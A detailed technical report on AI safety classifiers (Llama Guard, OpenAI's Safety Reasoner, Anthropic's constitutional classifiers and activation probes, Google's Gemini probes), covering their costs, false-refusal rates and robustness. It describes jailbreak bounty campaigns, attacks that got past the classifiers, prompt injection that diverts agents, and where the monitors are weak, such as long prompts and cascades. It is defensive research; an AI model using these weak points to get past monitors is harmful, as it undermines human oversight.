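Meta's researchers found existing moderation tools unsuitable for chatbots because the tools did not distinguish between a user asking for something harmful and a model supplying it, and each enforced a fixed policy. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced a *moderation model*, a language model trained to label requests and answers by category of harm. The researchers built it from Llama 2 7B, the smallest Llama 2 model, partly to keep running costs down.

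For each check, the operator's software assembles a prompt with four parts:

1. an instruction to assess either the user's messages or the chatbot's;
2. a numbered list of harm categories, which can include descriptions of what each one forbids;
3. the conversation;
4. the required format of the verdict.

Llama Guard then writes "safe" or "unsafe". If it writes "unsafe", it lists the codes of the violated categories on a second line. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, and a chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe under the category for criminal planning.

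This design takes fairly little compute even though it uses a language model, because "safe" and "unsafe" are single tokens and nearly all the work is the parallel pass over the prompt. The operator can also use the probability of that first token as a score and set a threshold for blocking. The category list comes before the conversation and stays the same across requests, so a server can reuse its KV cache. It would need one stored copy for checking users' messages and another for answers, because the opening instruction differs.

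An operator changes what the model looks for by editing the category list. Inan and colleagues prepared the model for this during training. They randomly removed categories that an example did not violate. In other cases, they removed the categories it did violate and changed the correct verdict to "safe". The model therefore had to rely on the list it was given instead of memorising a fixed set of rules.

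On OpenAI's public moderation dataset, which follows different rules, Llama Guard had an AUPRC of 0.837 with its original categories. Replacing these with OpenAI's categories raised the score to 0.847, and adding descriptions and a few examples for each category raised it to 0.872. OpenAI's own classifier scored 0.856. Editing the prompt helped, but the gains were small because the original categories already did well.

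Developers can also adapt Llama Guard by fine-tuning it. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations between users and a chatbot, Llama Guard needed only 20 per cent of the training data to match an ordinary Llama 2 7B model trained on all of it.

The table shows how well Llama Guard recognised harmful prompts without any such fine-tuning.

| Test set (AUPRC) | Llama Guard | OpenAI's API | Perspective API |
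|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's test set | 0.945 | 0.764 | 0.728 |
| OpenAI's dataset | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| ToxicChat | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |

Llama Guard's large lead on Meta's test set is weak evidence that it is the better tool, because Meta's staff labelled that set by the same rules as Llama Guard's training data. ToxicChat is a fairer test because none of the three tools had trained on it. Llama Guard's lead there is much smaller, and all the scores are far lower. An operator with its own traffic and rules would probably get results closer to those on ToxicChat.

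Inan and colleagues also warn that Llama Guard may perform poorly in languages other than English and misjudge cases that require knowledge it lacks. Because it is a language model, text in the conversation might also manipulate its verdict. A classifier that only outputs scores does not follow instructions, though it can still make mistakes.

Meta has since extended the family to more kinds of content:

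| Model | Parameters | Content | Harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard (2023) | 7 billion | Text | 6 |
| Llama Guard 2 (2024) | 8 billion | Text | 11 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 or 8 billion | Text | 14 for the 8B version |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 11 billion | Text and images | 13 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | Text and images | 14 |

Puter, a company that gives developers access to models, charged 20 US cents per million tokens for Llama Guard 2, according to its page *Meta Llama*. At that price, checking a conversation of 2,000 tokens cost about 0.04 cents. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Llama Guard* reports that Llama Guard 3 added support for eight languages. The model card in Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* describes training examples for two newer risks, web searches by a chatbot and the abuse of tools that run code. Meta designed the 1-billion-parameter version to make moderation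 cheaper and compressed one variant to run on mobile devices, according to the model card reproduced in Hugging Face's *Llama Guard 3 1B INT4*.

According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 can replace both the 8-billion and the 11-billion-parameter versions. Its categories include violent crimes, child exploitation, defamation, elections and specialised medical or legal advice, and operators can still rewrite the descriptions. Assuming two operations per parameter, it needs about 24 billion operations per token, compared with 14 billion for the original Llama Guard and 2 billion for the smallest Llama Guard 3.

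### What Meta runs in its own products

Meta uses classifiers in its assistant, Meta AI. Meta (2024) described filters that check users' prompts and also check answers before users see them. It also said it had used large language models built specifically to help catch safety violations. These could be Llama Guard models, but Meta did not name them. The same announcement presents Llama Guard 2 as a tool for outside developers.

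Meta has been more explicit about its use of LlamaFirewall, a security system for *agents*, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using tools such as a web browser. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) states that Meta uses the system in production. It has three main components. PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that detects jailbreaks, and CodeShield scans generated code for insecure patterns. AlignmentCheck is an experimental reasoning monitor that uses a large language model to examine an agent's written reasoning for signs that hidden instructions, for example on a web page, have diverted the agent from the user's task. Llama Guard is not among the three components, and the paper discusses it as earlier related work.

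The larger version of PromptGuard 2 has 86 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Llama Guard 4, and the smaller version has 22 million. On an A100 graphics processor, the larger version took 92 milliseconds to check 512 tokens and the smaller one took 19. When Chennabasappa and colleagues set each version to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts, the larger one caught 97.5 per cent of jailbreaks on a private English test and the smaller one caught 88.7 per cent. The classifier can be this small because it only looks for wording typical of jailbreaks, such as an instruction to ignore all previous rules, and does not judge whether a request is harmful.

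Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, from April 2026, covered the model that Meta was releasing as the basis of Meta AI. It describes mechanisms to detect persistent misuse and to monitor potentially dangerous users over time. Attacks seeking help with cyber misuse succeeded 9.0 per cent of the time against the model and 8.2 per cent against Meta AI, the finished product, so the product's additional protections made only a small difference in that test.

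Meta clearly runs classifiers in its own products, but Llama Guard is not known to be one of them by the standard of evidence applied to decoding-time methods. Llama Guard's published size and accuracy are therefore a guide to the compute and error rate of this kind of check in general, but not to those of Meta's own classifiers.

### OpenAI's Safety Reasoner

OpenAI says its safety system includes Safety Reasoner, an internal model that receives a written policy and some content, writes out its reasoning about how the policy applies, and then gives a verdict. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its judgements matched those of human experts. In October 2025, the company released gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that uses the same approach and that anyone can download and run.

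Because the policy is part of the input, OpenAI can change a rule in its live products faster than it can retrain a classifier. Llama Guard's editable category list offers some of the same flexibility, but it gives its verdict immediately. OpenAI recommends the reasoning approach for new or changing harms, subtle cases that smaller classifiers handle badly, and risks with too few examples to train a good classifier.

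The main drawback of reasoning monitors is delay. According to OpenAI, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model has 117 billion parameters but only 5.1 billion active ones, so each token takes about 10 billion operations, less than half of what Llama Guard 4 needs. To check a conversation of 1,500 tokens, Llama Guard 4 performs about 48 trillion operations with a category list of 500 tokens. The reasoning model performs about 31 trillion with a policy of 1,000 tokens and 500 tokens of reasoning. But it has to write those 500 tokens one after another, which takes ten seconds at 50 tokens per second, whereas Llama Guard 4 processes its input in parallel and then writes only a token or two.

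OpenAI limits this burden with a *cascade*, in which a classifier that needs little compute checks everything and sends only suspicious cases to one that needs more. For fields such as biology and self-harm, small classifiers like those behind the Moderation API first pick out content in the field. Safety Reasoner then examines only that content and classifies it in more detail, which helps determine how the system should respond. OpenAI says this is part of the safeguards for GPT-5 and for ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks.

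The average cost of a cascade is

$$C = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ is the cost of the first check, $c_2$ the cost of the second, and $f$ the fraction of traffic that receives the second check. If the first check adds 1 per cent to the work of answering, the second adds 60 per cent, and 5 per cent of requests go on to the second, the average overhead is 4 per cent.

The second model never examines what the first one misses, so OpenAI tunes the first for high recall and accepts more false alarms. In the earlier example of 10,000 prompts, the classifier flagged 4 prompts about self-harm and 100 others. That many false alarms would be intolerable if the classifier were the only filter, but as the first stage of a cascade it would send about 1 per cent of the traffic to the reasoning model, which could clear most of the harmless prompts.

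OpenAI also varies when Safety Reasoner runs. For image generation and OpenAI's video model, Sora 2, Safety Reasoner checks the output step by step and can block it in real time. In some other cases, it runs asynchronously, so the user does not have to wait and OpenAI can still intervene if the check finds something unsafe. An asynchronous check takes just as much computation and, like Microsoft's asynchronous filter, may finish too late to withhold dangerous instructions, but it could still help OpenAI act against someone who keeps asking for them.

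### The 16 per cent figure

In some recent launches, according to OpenAI, safety reasoning took as much as 16 per cent of total compute. This is a share of the total and not an overhead on top of the rest. If everything else took 84 units of computation, safety reasoning took 16, and the overhead was

$$\frac{0.16}{1-0.16} \approx 0.19$$

or about 19 per cent. That is not far below the 23.7 per cent that Sharma and colleagues estimated for Anthropic's classifier.

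The comparison is approximate because OpenAI does not define "total compute". If the term covers only serving users, 19 per cent is the inference overhead of Safety Reasoner, possibly excluding the small classifiers that run before it. If it also includes training, the overhead on serving alone would be higher. OpenAI also does not name the launches, which may include image or video products whose compute needs differ greatly from those of a chatbot.

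The figure is also a maximum. OpenAI says it often starts a launch with stricter policies and uses relatively large amounts of compute to apply them carefully, then adjusts the policies as it learns more about the risks. The average across all its products over a longer period could be much lower.

Still, 19 per cent is a lot for a system meant to examine only selected content. OpenAI was either checking a large share of requests or using a lot of computation on each check, but it has not published the share. If Safety Reasoner examined 5 per cent of requests, each check would have needed almost four times as much computation as answering an average request. If it examined 30 per cent, each check would have needed about two thirds as much.

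### Where the reasoning approach falls short

OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard can be less accurate than classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples, so a dedicated classifier may be worth the effort for complex risks. It also says the model is slow and needs a lot of compute, which makes it hard to run on all the content of a large platform. Safety Reasoner has the same speed and compute problem, so OpenAI runs smaller classifiers before it.

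OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports an internal accuracy test in which each model received several policies at once and earned credit for an example only if its verdict was right under every policy. Safety Reasoner succeeded on 52.2 per cent of the examples, the two gpt-oss-safeguard models on 46.3 and 43.6 per cent, and GPT-5 in its reasoning mode on 43.2 per cent. Specialised training allowed fairly small models to match or beat a much more capable general one. The differences were small on older public datasets, which require simpler judgements. On ToxicChat, the four models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 79.3 to 81.3 per cent.

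None of these comparisons includes a conventional classifier trained on labelled examples, so they do not show how much accuracy OpenAI gives up for flexibility. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's written reasoning can contain invented material, including rules that do not match the policy it was given. An operator can use the reasoning to investigate a surprising verdict, but cannot assume it describes the policy correctly.

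## How do constitutional classifiers and activation probes work, and how did their cost fall?

OpenAI's Safety Reasoner receives a written policy each time it checks content, and it reasons at length about how the policy applies. Anthropic uses written rules to generate training examples for a *constitutional classifier*. Once trained, the classifier produces a result almost immediately, without writing out any reasoning.

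In early 2025 these classifiers added an estimated 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model they guarded. A year later, Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported an added cost of about 1 per cent for a newer design. Much of the saving came from an *activation probe*, a very small classifier that uses internal values the main model has already computed.

### From written rules to a trained classifier

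The written rules, which Anthropic calls a constitution, list forbidden and permitted kinds of content in ordinary language. Sharma and colleagues published the one they used against chemical weapons. Its forbidden list covers acquiring, producing and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. Its permitted list is much longer and includes household cleaning products, common medicines, the chemistry of cooking and school laboratory work. The permitted list is meant to limit false refusals, since a classifier trained only on dangerous examples of chemistry might flag any question about chemistry.

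A language model without safety training uses the rules to write requests in every category, then harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. To create more examples, the researchers translate and paraphrase these texts and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. A separate automated process generates new attacks. The researchers also add a large pool of harmless text collected from contractors, not users.

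Real traffic contains very few examples of the rarest harms. This was a problem for OpenAI's moderation model, and this procedure avoids it. It also makes the classifier fairly easy to change. To cover a new danger, Anthropic edits the constitution, generates new examples and retrains. That takes longer than editing Safety Reasoner's policy, but nobody has to label examples by hand.

The 2025 system has two classifiers, both fine-tuned language models. The input classifier processes the whole prompt in one pass and predicts a single token as its verdict. The output classifier has an extra layer that scores the text so far after each token of the answer, and the server uses this score to decide whether to stop the stream.

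To train the output classifier, Sharma and colleagues minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

Here $t_{1:T}$ is a complete answer of $T$ tokens, and $y$ is 1 if that answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. The sum runs over every prefix, and each prefix carries the label of the whole answer, as in FUDGE. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$, the binary cross-entropy, is $-\log p$ for a harmful answer and $-\log(1-p)$ for a harmless one, so it is large when the classifier gives the wrong label a high probability. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}$ is the usual penalty for mispredicting the next token. Including it with weight $\lambda$ stops the classifier from drifting too far from an ordinary language model.

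In live use, a single high score ends the answer, and nothing that the classifier computes afterwards can undo that. The training should therefore judge the classifier by the highest score it has given so far. But if only the highest-scoring token counts, the other tokens teach the classifier nothing, and training becomes unstable. Sharma and colleagues start with the score at each token and shift gradually to the running maximum:

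$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = (1-\omega)\,\sigma(z_{T'}) + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} \sigma(z_\tau)$$

In this formula, $z$ is the classifier's raw score, and $\sigma$ converts it to a probability. The weight $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during the first three quarters of training.

A streaming classifier can recognise a harmful answer too late, after the user has already seen harmful text. To measure how often this happens, the researchers took 10,000 answers to attack prompts and cut each one off where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases (1.17 per cent), the text the user would have seen was harmful.

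### The prototype and the practical version

The prototype's classifiers were fine-tuned copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model they guarded, so each was as large as the main model. Anthropic set them to be strict, so they blocked about 44 per cent of Claude.ai's traffic.

Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, to invite 405 people to attack the prototype. About 183 actively took part. They were looking for a *universal jailbreak*, a prompting strategy that gets past a model's safeguards on most harmful questions in a field. The test was ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A grading model counted an answer as a success if it contained at least half the detail an unguarded model would have given. The prize was up to $15,000. The attackers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90 per cent confidence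 interval 3,242 to 7,417).

They submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Nine of them answered more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report answered more than five.

Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model. They also expanded the permitted list and reset the thresholds. On automated attacks, this version lowered the jailbreak success rate from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic noted in its announcement that this increase was not statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

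The human attackers had tested the strict prototype. The practical version, which had the low overhead and low refusal rate, faced only automated attacks in the paper. Anthropic followed up in February 2025 with a week-long public demonstration focused on chemical weapons. By its count, 339 people who passed at least one of the eight levels spent about 3,700 hours on it. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with what Anthropic judged to be a universal jailbreak.

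### What the 23.7 per cent measures

Sharma and colleagues calculated the 23.7 per cent figure from prices and token counts, without timing any hardware. They took 1,000 Claude.ai requests, which averaged 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens, and applied Anthropic's public prices for the main model and the classifiers. The figure therefore measures extra computation only if prices are proportional to computation.

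About 97 per cent of the tokens that the classifiers processed were in the prompts, so checking the input accounted for nearly all of the overhead. The same classifiers would add a smaller percentage of overhead on short prompts with long answers, because the main model has to write the answer while a classifier only has to read it, and writing takes more compute per token.

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic presented this overhead as moderate and as evidence that the system is practical. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that the overhead and the refusal rate had limited the system's viability. Several people, including Sharma, worked on both papers.

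The two judgements rest on different comparisons. An overhead of 23.7 per cent was a great improvement on a prototype that refused 44 per cent of traffic and used two classifiers as large as the main model, but it looks high next to a system that adds a small fraction as much. Anthropic's conduct is consistent with both judgements. In May 2025 it announced that it had put constitutional classifiers on the inputs and outputs of Claude Opus 4, so an overhead of roughly this kind did not prevent their use on a model that the company thought might be dangerous, though it gave the company a reason to look for a method with lower overhead before guarding more models.

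### Reusing the main model's computation

A separate classifier processes text that the main model has already processed. The main model has already turned every token into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, which represent much of the text's meaning. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues examined how much a classifier could reuse these activations.

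The researchers tried two approaches. One was a *linear probe*, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The other retrained a copy of the main model's last layer as a classifier, so that the two share every earlier layer. Neither changes the model that answers users. The researchers saw this as an advantage over training the main model to be more robust, which can have side effects and makes the model harder to patch.

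The tests used models from the Claude 3 Sonnet family and prompts about biological weapons. For comparison, the researchers trained separate classifiers of four sizes, with overheads of 0.6, 2, 9 and 25 per cent. A single retrained layer performed about as well as the classifier with the 25 per cent overhead. The better probes performed between the classifiers with overheads of 2 and 9 per cent. Anthropic keeps the main model's architecture secret, so the overheads given for the new methods (about 4 per cent for the retrained layer and 0.1 per cent for a simple probe) are only illustrative.

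One simple probe took the average over all the tokens in the prompt, and did worse than even the smallest separate classifier. In a long prompt, a short dangerous passage hardly changes the average. The researchers got much better results from an *exponential moving average*, which gives most weight to the latest tokens:

$$\text{EMA}_t = \alpha\, s_t + (1-\alpha)\,\text{EMA}_{t-1}$$

Here $s_t$ is the probe's score at token $t$, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The prompt's final score is the highest value the average reaches, so a dangerous passage counts wherever it appears.

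Using this probe as the first stage of a cascade cut the cost more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. However, the researchers caution that they had not tested the probes against anyone attacking them directly. They had made about 4,000 of the attack prompts by transforming a fixed set of dangerous questions, and another 2,500 came from people who had been trying to beat other classifiers. A cascade might also be an easier target, since attackers would need to fool only the weak first stage.

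### One classifier for the whole exchange

Further testing of the 2025 design, which checked requests and answers separately, showed that some answers look harmless on their own but are clearly dangerous when read with the request that produced them. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues therefore replaced the separate classifiers with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the request first and then checks the answer a batch of tokens at a time, with the request still in its context.

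The exchange classifier increased the cost of classification, not of the whole service, by 50 per cent over the pair it replaced. The older pair in this comparison used Claude 3.5 Haiku for the input and a smaller internal model for the output, while the exchange classifier used Haiku for both.

The researchers then arranged two exchange classifiers in a cascade. The first, a model about a third the size of the second, checked all traffic and passed on roughly 10 per cent of it. The second, built from the newer Claude Haiku 4.5, decided whether to refuse. This system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier.

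The cascade itself accounts for only part of that saving. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, updating the second-stage classifier and the software that ran it cut compute threefold, which leaves a factor of about 1.8 for the cascade. The first stage, $c_1$ in the cascade formula $C = c_1 + f c_2$, used 77 per cent of the remaining compute because it still processed every token of every conversation. A probe could reduce $c_1$ to almost nothing.

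### How the probe works

While the main model writes its answer, the probe calculates after each token

$$p(y=1 \mid x_{1:t}) = \sigma\big(W^\top \psi_t(x_{1:t}) + b\big)$$

Here $x_{1:t}$ is the conversation up to token $t$, $\psi_t$ is a single list of the main model's activations at that token from all its layers, and $W$ and $b$ are learned numbers. The result is a prefix score like the 2025 output classifier's, but the probe computes it with only one multiplication and one addition per activation.

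Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a model with 46 layers and a width of 4,096. A probe on it needs $2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096$, or about 377,000, operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, more than 20,000 times as many.

A single odd token can easily cause a probe this simple to make an error, so in training the researchers average its raw scores over 16 consecutive tokens. In live use they take an exponential moving average instead, so that the server has to store only one number per conversation.

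They also change how the training treats prefixes. Suppose that two conversations begin with the same 50 harmless tokens and only one of them becomes dangerous. The usual loss gives those 50 tokens the label "harmful" in one conversation and "harmless" in the other, which pushes the probe towards a score of 0.5 on text that is perfectly innocent. Their loss instead weights each position by how suspicious the probe already finds it:

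$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t} w_t\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the averaged raw score, and $\tau$, set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. A position with a raw score of 2 counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −4. In a harmful conversation, the probe can therefore give the innocent opening a low score with almost no penalty, as long as its scores rise later. In a harmless conversation, one confident false alarm receives nearly all the weight. This matches live use, where a single alarm can end the answer.

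The researchers tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 against about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red teaming, with each classifier set to flag 0.1 per cent of a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. About 1.4 per cent of the attacks succeeded against the probe. It did better than the smaller of the two separate classifiers in the cascade and almost as well as the one built from Haiku 4.5, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions.

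Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone, and better than combining the two separate classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier tend to make different mistakes, possibly because the probe uses the main model's activations and the classifier uses the text. The researchers chose the weights for each combination using the same attacks they used to measure success, which makes the results look slightly too good, but equal weights did nearly as well.

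In the final system, the probe checks all traffic. If its score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier built from Haiku 4.5, and the server combines the two raw scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

On live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5 per cent of exchanges. The rest needed no separate classifier at all.

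### From 150 to 3.5

The table shows the cost of each system's classifiers, with the older pair of separate classifiers set to 100. A high-risk weakness is an attack that got the guarded model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Relative cost | High-risk weaknesses | Attack attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
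| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then Haiku 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last cost is close to the cascade formula's prediction. The updated Haiku classifier costs a third as much as the original exchange classifier, or about 50 on this scale. Running it on 5.5 per cent of traffic costs 2.75, and the probe adds almost nothing. The difference could come from rounding or escalated conversations being longer than average.

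These figures are relative, so converting them into an overhead requires knowing how much compute the main model uses. If the older pair added 23.7 per cent, the new system would add about 0.8 per cent (3.5 per cent of 23.7). This conversion is rough because Sharma and colleagues calculated their overhead for a different pair from the one in the table.

Anthropic estimates that the system would add roughly 1 per cent to the cost of serving traffic on Claude Opus 4. But the system's month on live traffic was with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which belongs to a cheaper line of models. Anthropic has not published the overhead for Sonnet 4.5. It was probably still small but above 1 per cent, because the same Haiku classifier is a larger fraction of a cheaper model's cost.

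The effect on speed should also be small. The server can calculate the probe's score while the main model keeps writing. An exchange has to wait for another model only if it is escalated and the server holds back text until that model finishes.

### Why the refusal rates do not match

Sharma and colleagues reported 0.38 per cent for the practical version of their system, but the table gives 0.073 per cent for a system of the same type. The 0.38 figure is the difference between refusal rates with and without classifiers on 5,000 sampled conversations, and it has a wide margin of error. The 0.073 per cent is the share of live queries that the classifiers refused in their first week of use.

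The practical version also covered only chemical weapons, and the researchers had allowed it to raise refusals by up to 0.5 percentage points on one set of ordinary conversations. The classifiers in the table covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and had a stricter limit of a 0.1 per cent refusal rate on the same kind of data. Covering more subjects would normally raise refusals. When Sharma and colleagues applied their improved methods to all four types of weapon, the resulting system refused about 1.74 per cent of Claude.ai traffic. By that measure, the later implementation was a large improvement even before the exchange classifier was introduced.

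Anthropic describes the new system's refusal rate of 0.05 per cent as an 87 per cent drop, which is correct only against the earlier figure of 0.38 per cent. Against the 0.073 per cent in the table, the drop is about 32 per cent. The final system refused slightly more often than the two just before it, perhaps because the probe tends to flag harmless science. Anthropic also calls the 0.05 per cent a refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those refusals were presumably correct, so the false refusal rate is at most 0.05 per cent, or one query in 2,000.

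### How strong the evidence of robustness is

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used much the same procedure as in 2025, with eight questions and prizes of up to $35,000. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk weakness, which took 30 hours to find. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model.

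The number of weaknesses per thousand attempts fell from 0.019 for the separate classifiers to 0.005 for the final system, but so few weaknesses were found that the drop could be due to chance. If the final system had been no stronger than the separate classifiers, 198,000 attempts would have turned up about 3.7 weaknesses on average. There would still have been about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none, assuming that each attempt has the same small, independent chance of success. The campaigns also differed in their rewards, four of their eight questions and the Claude models being guarded.

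The results also depend on the attackers' skill. The researchers report in a footnote that experts outside the prize programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, using automated tools and a great deal of effort. The evidence supports the claim that the final system is about as robust as its predecessors at a small fraction of the cost, but gives weaker support to the claim that it is more robust.

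An attacker who gets past the classifiers may receive worse answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that two of the attacks they studied reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a set of very difficult science questions from 74 per cent to 32 per cent in one case and 49 per cent in the other. They warn against relying on this effect, because the size of the loss varied so much that attackers could probably find methods that weaken the answers less.

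### Which Claude models have used which system

Claude Opus 4 launched in May 2025 with real-time classifiers on its inputs and outputs. Anthropic described them as a precaution because it had not established that the model needed them. Claude Sonnet 4, launched at the same time, stayed under the company's lower tier of protections, according to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*.

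The launch documents do not identify which version of the classifiers ran on Opus 4. In the later paper, attackers faced the separate classifiers on Claude Sonnet 3.7, the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade on Opus 4, and the probe system on Sonnet 4.5. The paper also gives refusal rates for each system's first week on live traffic, so Anthropic apparently deployed all four at some point. Opus 4 may well have moved from one version to the next during 2025, but Anthropic has published no dates.

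Cunningham, Wei and colleagues call the probe system's month on Sonnet 4.5 traffic a shadow deployment, which would normally mean that its verdicts did not affect users, while Anthropic's article for general readers calls it only a deployment. The paper's term is safer to follow because it is more specific and comes from the people who ran the test. On that reading, the 0.05 per cent is the share of queries that the system would have refused, and the probe may not yet have been protecting Sonnet 4.5.

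Some evidence suggests the design has since gone into service. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, Claude Opus 5, released in 2026, has cybersecurity safeguards in which a probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious conversations to a trained language model. This account is second-hand and concerns hacking, not weapons. Claude Fable 5 has classifiers for biology. Anthropic explains that when one of them fires, the request goes to Opus 5, which has less knowledge of the dangerous parts of biology, so the user may still get an answer. A false alarm therefore disrupts the user less than it would if the request were refused outright.

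### Google's probes for Gemini

Google has also studied probes on its own models. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. These requests are hard to classify because people who defend computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The study covers only prompts and does not test whether a probe could stop an answer halfway.

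The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a Gemini model check each prompt. The researchers also built a cascade that differs from Anthropic's. The probe's score alone determines the result when it is very low or very high, and a Gemini model checks only the cases in between. A cascade with Gemini 2.5 Flash made slightly fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error overlap.

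The main difficulty was long prompts. The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, and some had a harmful request inserted at the beginning, near the end or at the very end. The researchers had trained nearly all the probes on short prompts only, because training on long ones cost 22 times as much.

Averaging fails badly here. Suppose that 50 tokens of a harmful request each score 10 and 900,000 tokens of harmless code each score −1. The average is still almost exactly −1, so the probe reports nothing. The design that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over each group of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest:

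$$\max_t \; \frac{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-9}^{t} \alpha_j}$$

$v_j$ is the score of token $j$, and $\alpha_j$ is a weight the probe learned to give it. In the example, a group inside the harmful request scores 10 no matter how much code surrounds it.

Taking a maximum also risks false alarms, because any token in a 900,000-token prompt could trigger one. The table shows how several designs handled both problems. The final column covers short harmful requests that a Gemini model had rewritten to avoid detection.

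| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Ten-token groups (selected design) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Design found by automated search | 4.8% | 1.7% | 27.6% |
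| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

The first two probes, both based on earlier designs, were almost useless on long prompts. The exponential moving average, which Anthropic's researchers had proposed in 2025, caught nearly all the long attacks but flagged more than one in eight harmless prompts. It also flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations meant to resemble attacks. The two newer designs missed few attacks and flagged few harmless prompts. One came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs.

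These results may not apply to Anthropic's current probe, which uses every layer of the main model and a different training loss. Kramár and colleagues did not test such a design. But Anthropic's published comparison of probes and classifiers cut every conversation off at 20,000 tokens. That is close to the average length of a Claude.ai prompt in the 2025 paper, so many real prompts must have been longer. The month on Sonnet 4.5 traffic is evidence that the probe rarely causes false refusals on real prompts of any length. Anthropic has not published how many attacks it would miss in a prompt of several hundred thousand tokens.

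Kramár and colleagues conclude that the methods in their Gemini study do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. Even the classifier that missed the fewest rewritten attacks let through about 4 per cent of them, and it flagged 44 per cent of long harmless prompts.

Google nevertheless uses activation probes in its products, according to its own researchers. They say their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyberattacks in versions of Gemini that the public uses. They do not name the Gemini models, describe the probe design, or explain what happens when a probe raises an alarm.

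## Did developers adopt the cheap methods and leave the expensive ones?

For the most part, they did. The classifiers known to run in products need less computation on most requests than the decoding-time safety methods that are not known to be in use. But the ranking depends on the lengths of the prompt and the answer, and some decoding-time methods could need about as little computation as a classifier. Developers have also left a method that needs little computation unused for years, and they accept very large increases in computation when these improve the answers.

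### One request, counted in token passes

The published overheads come from different models and workloads, and some measure time while others measure price. The methods can be compared on one scale using a hypothetical request with a 1,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer. If running one token through the main model counts as one pass, the model uses 1,500 passes without any safety method. In this example, the classifier and the reward model each use a quarter as much compute per token as the main model.

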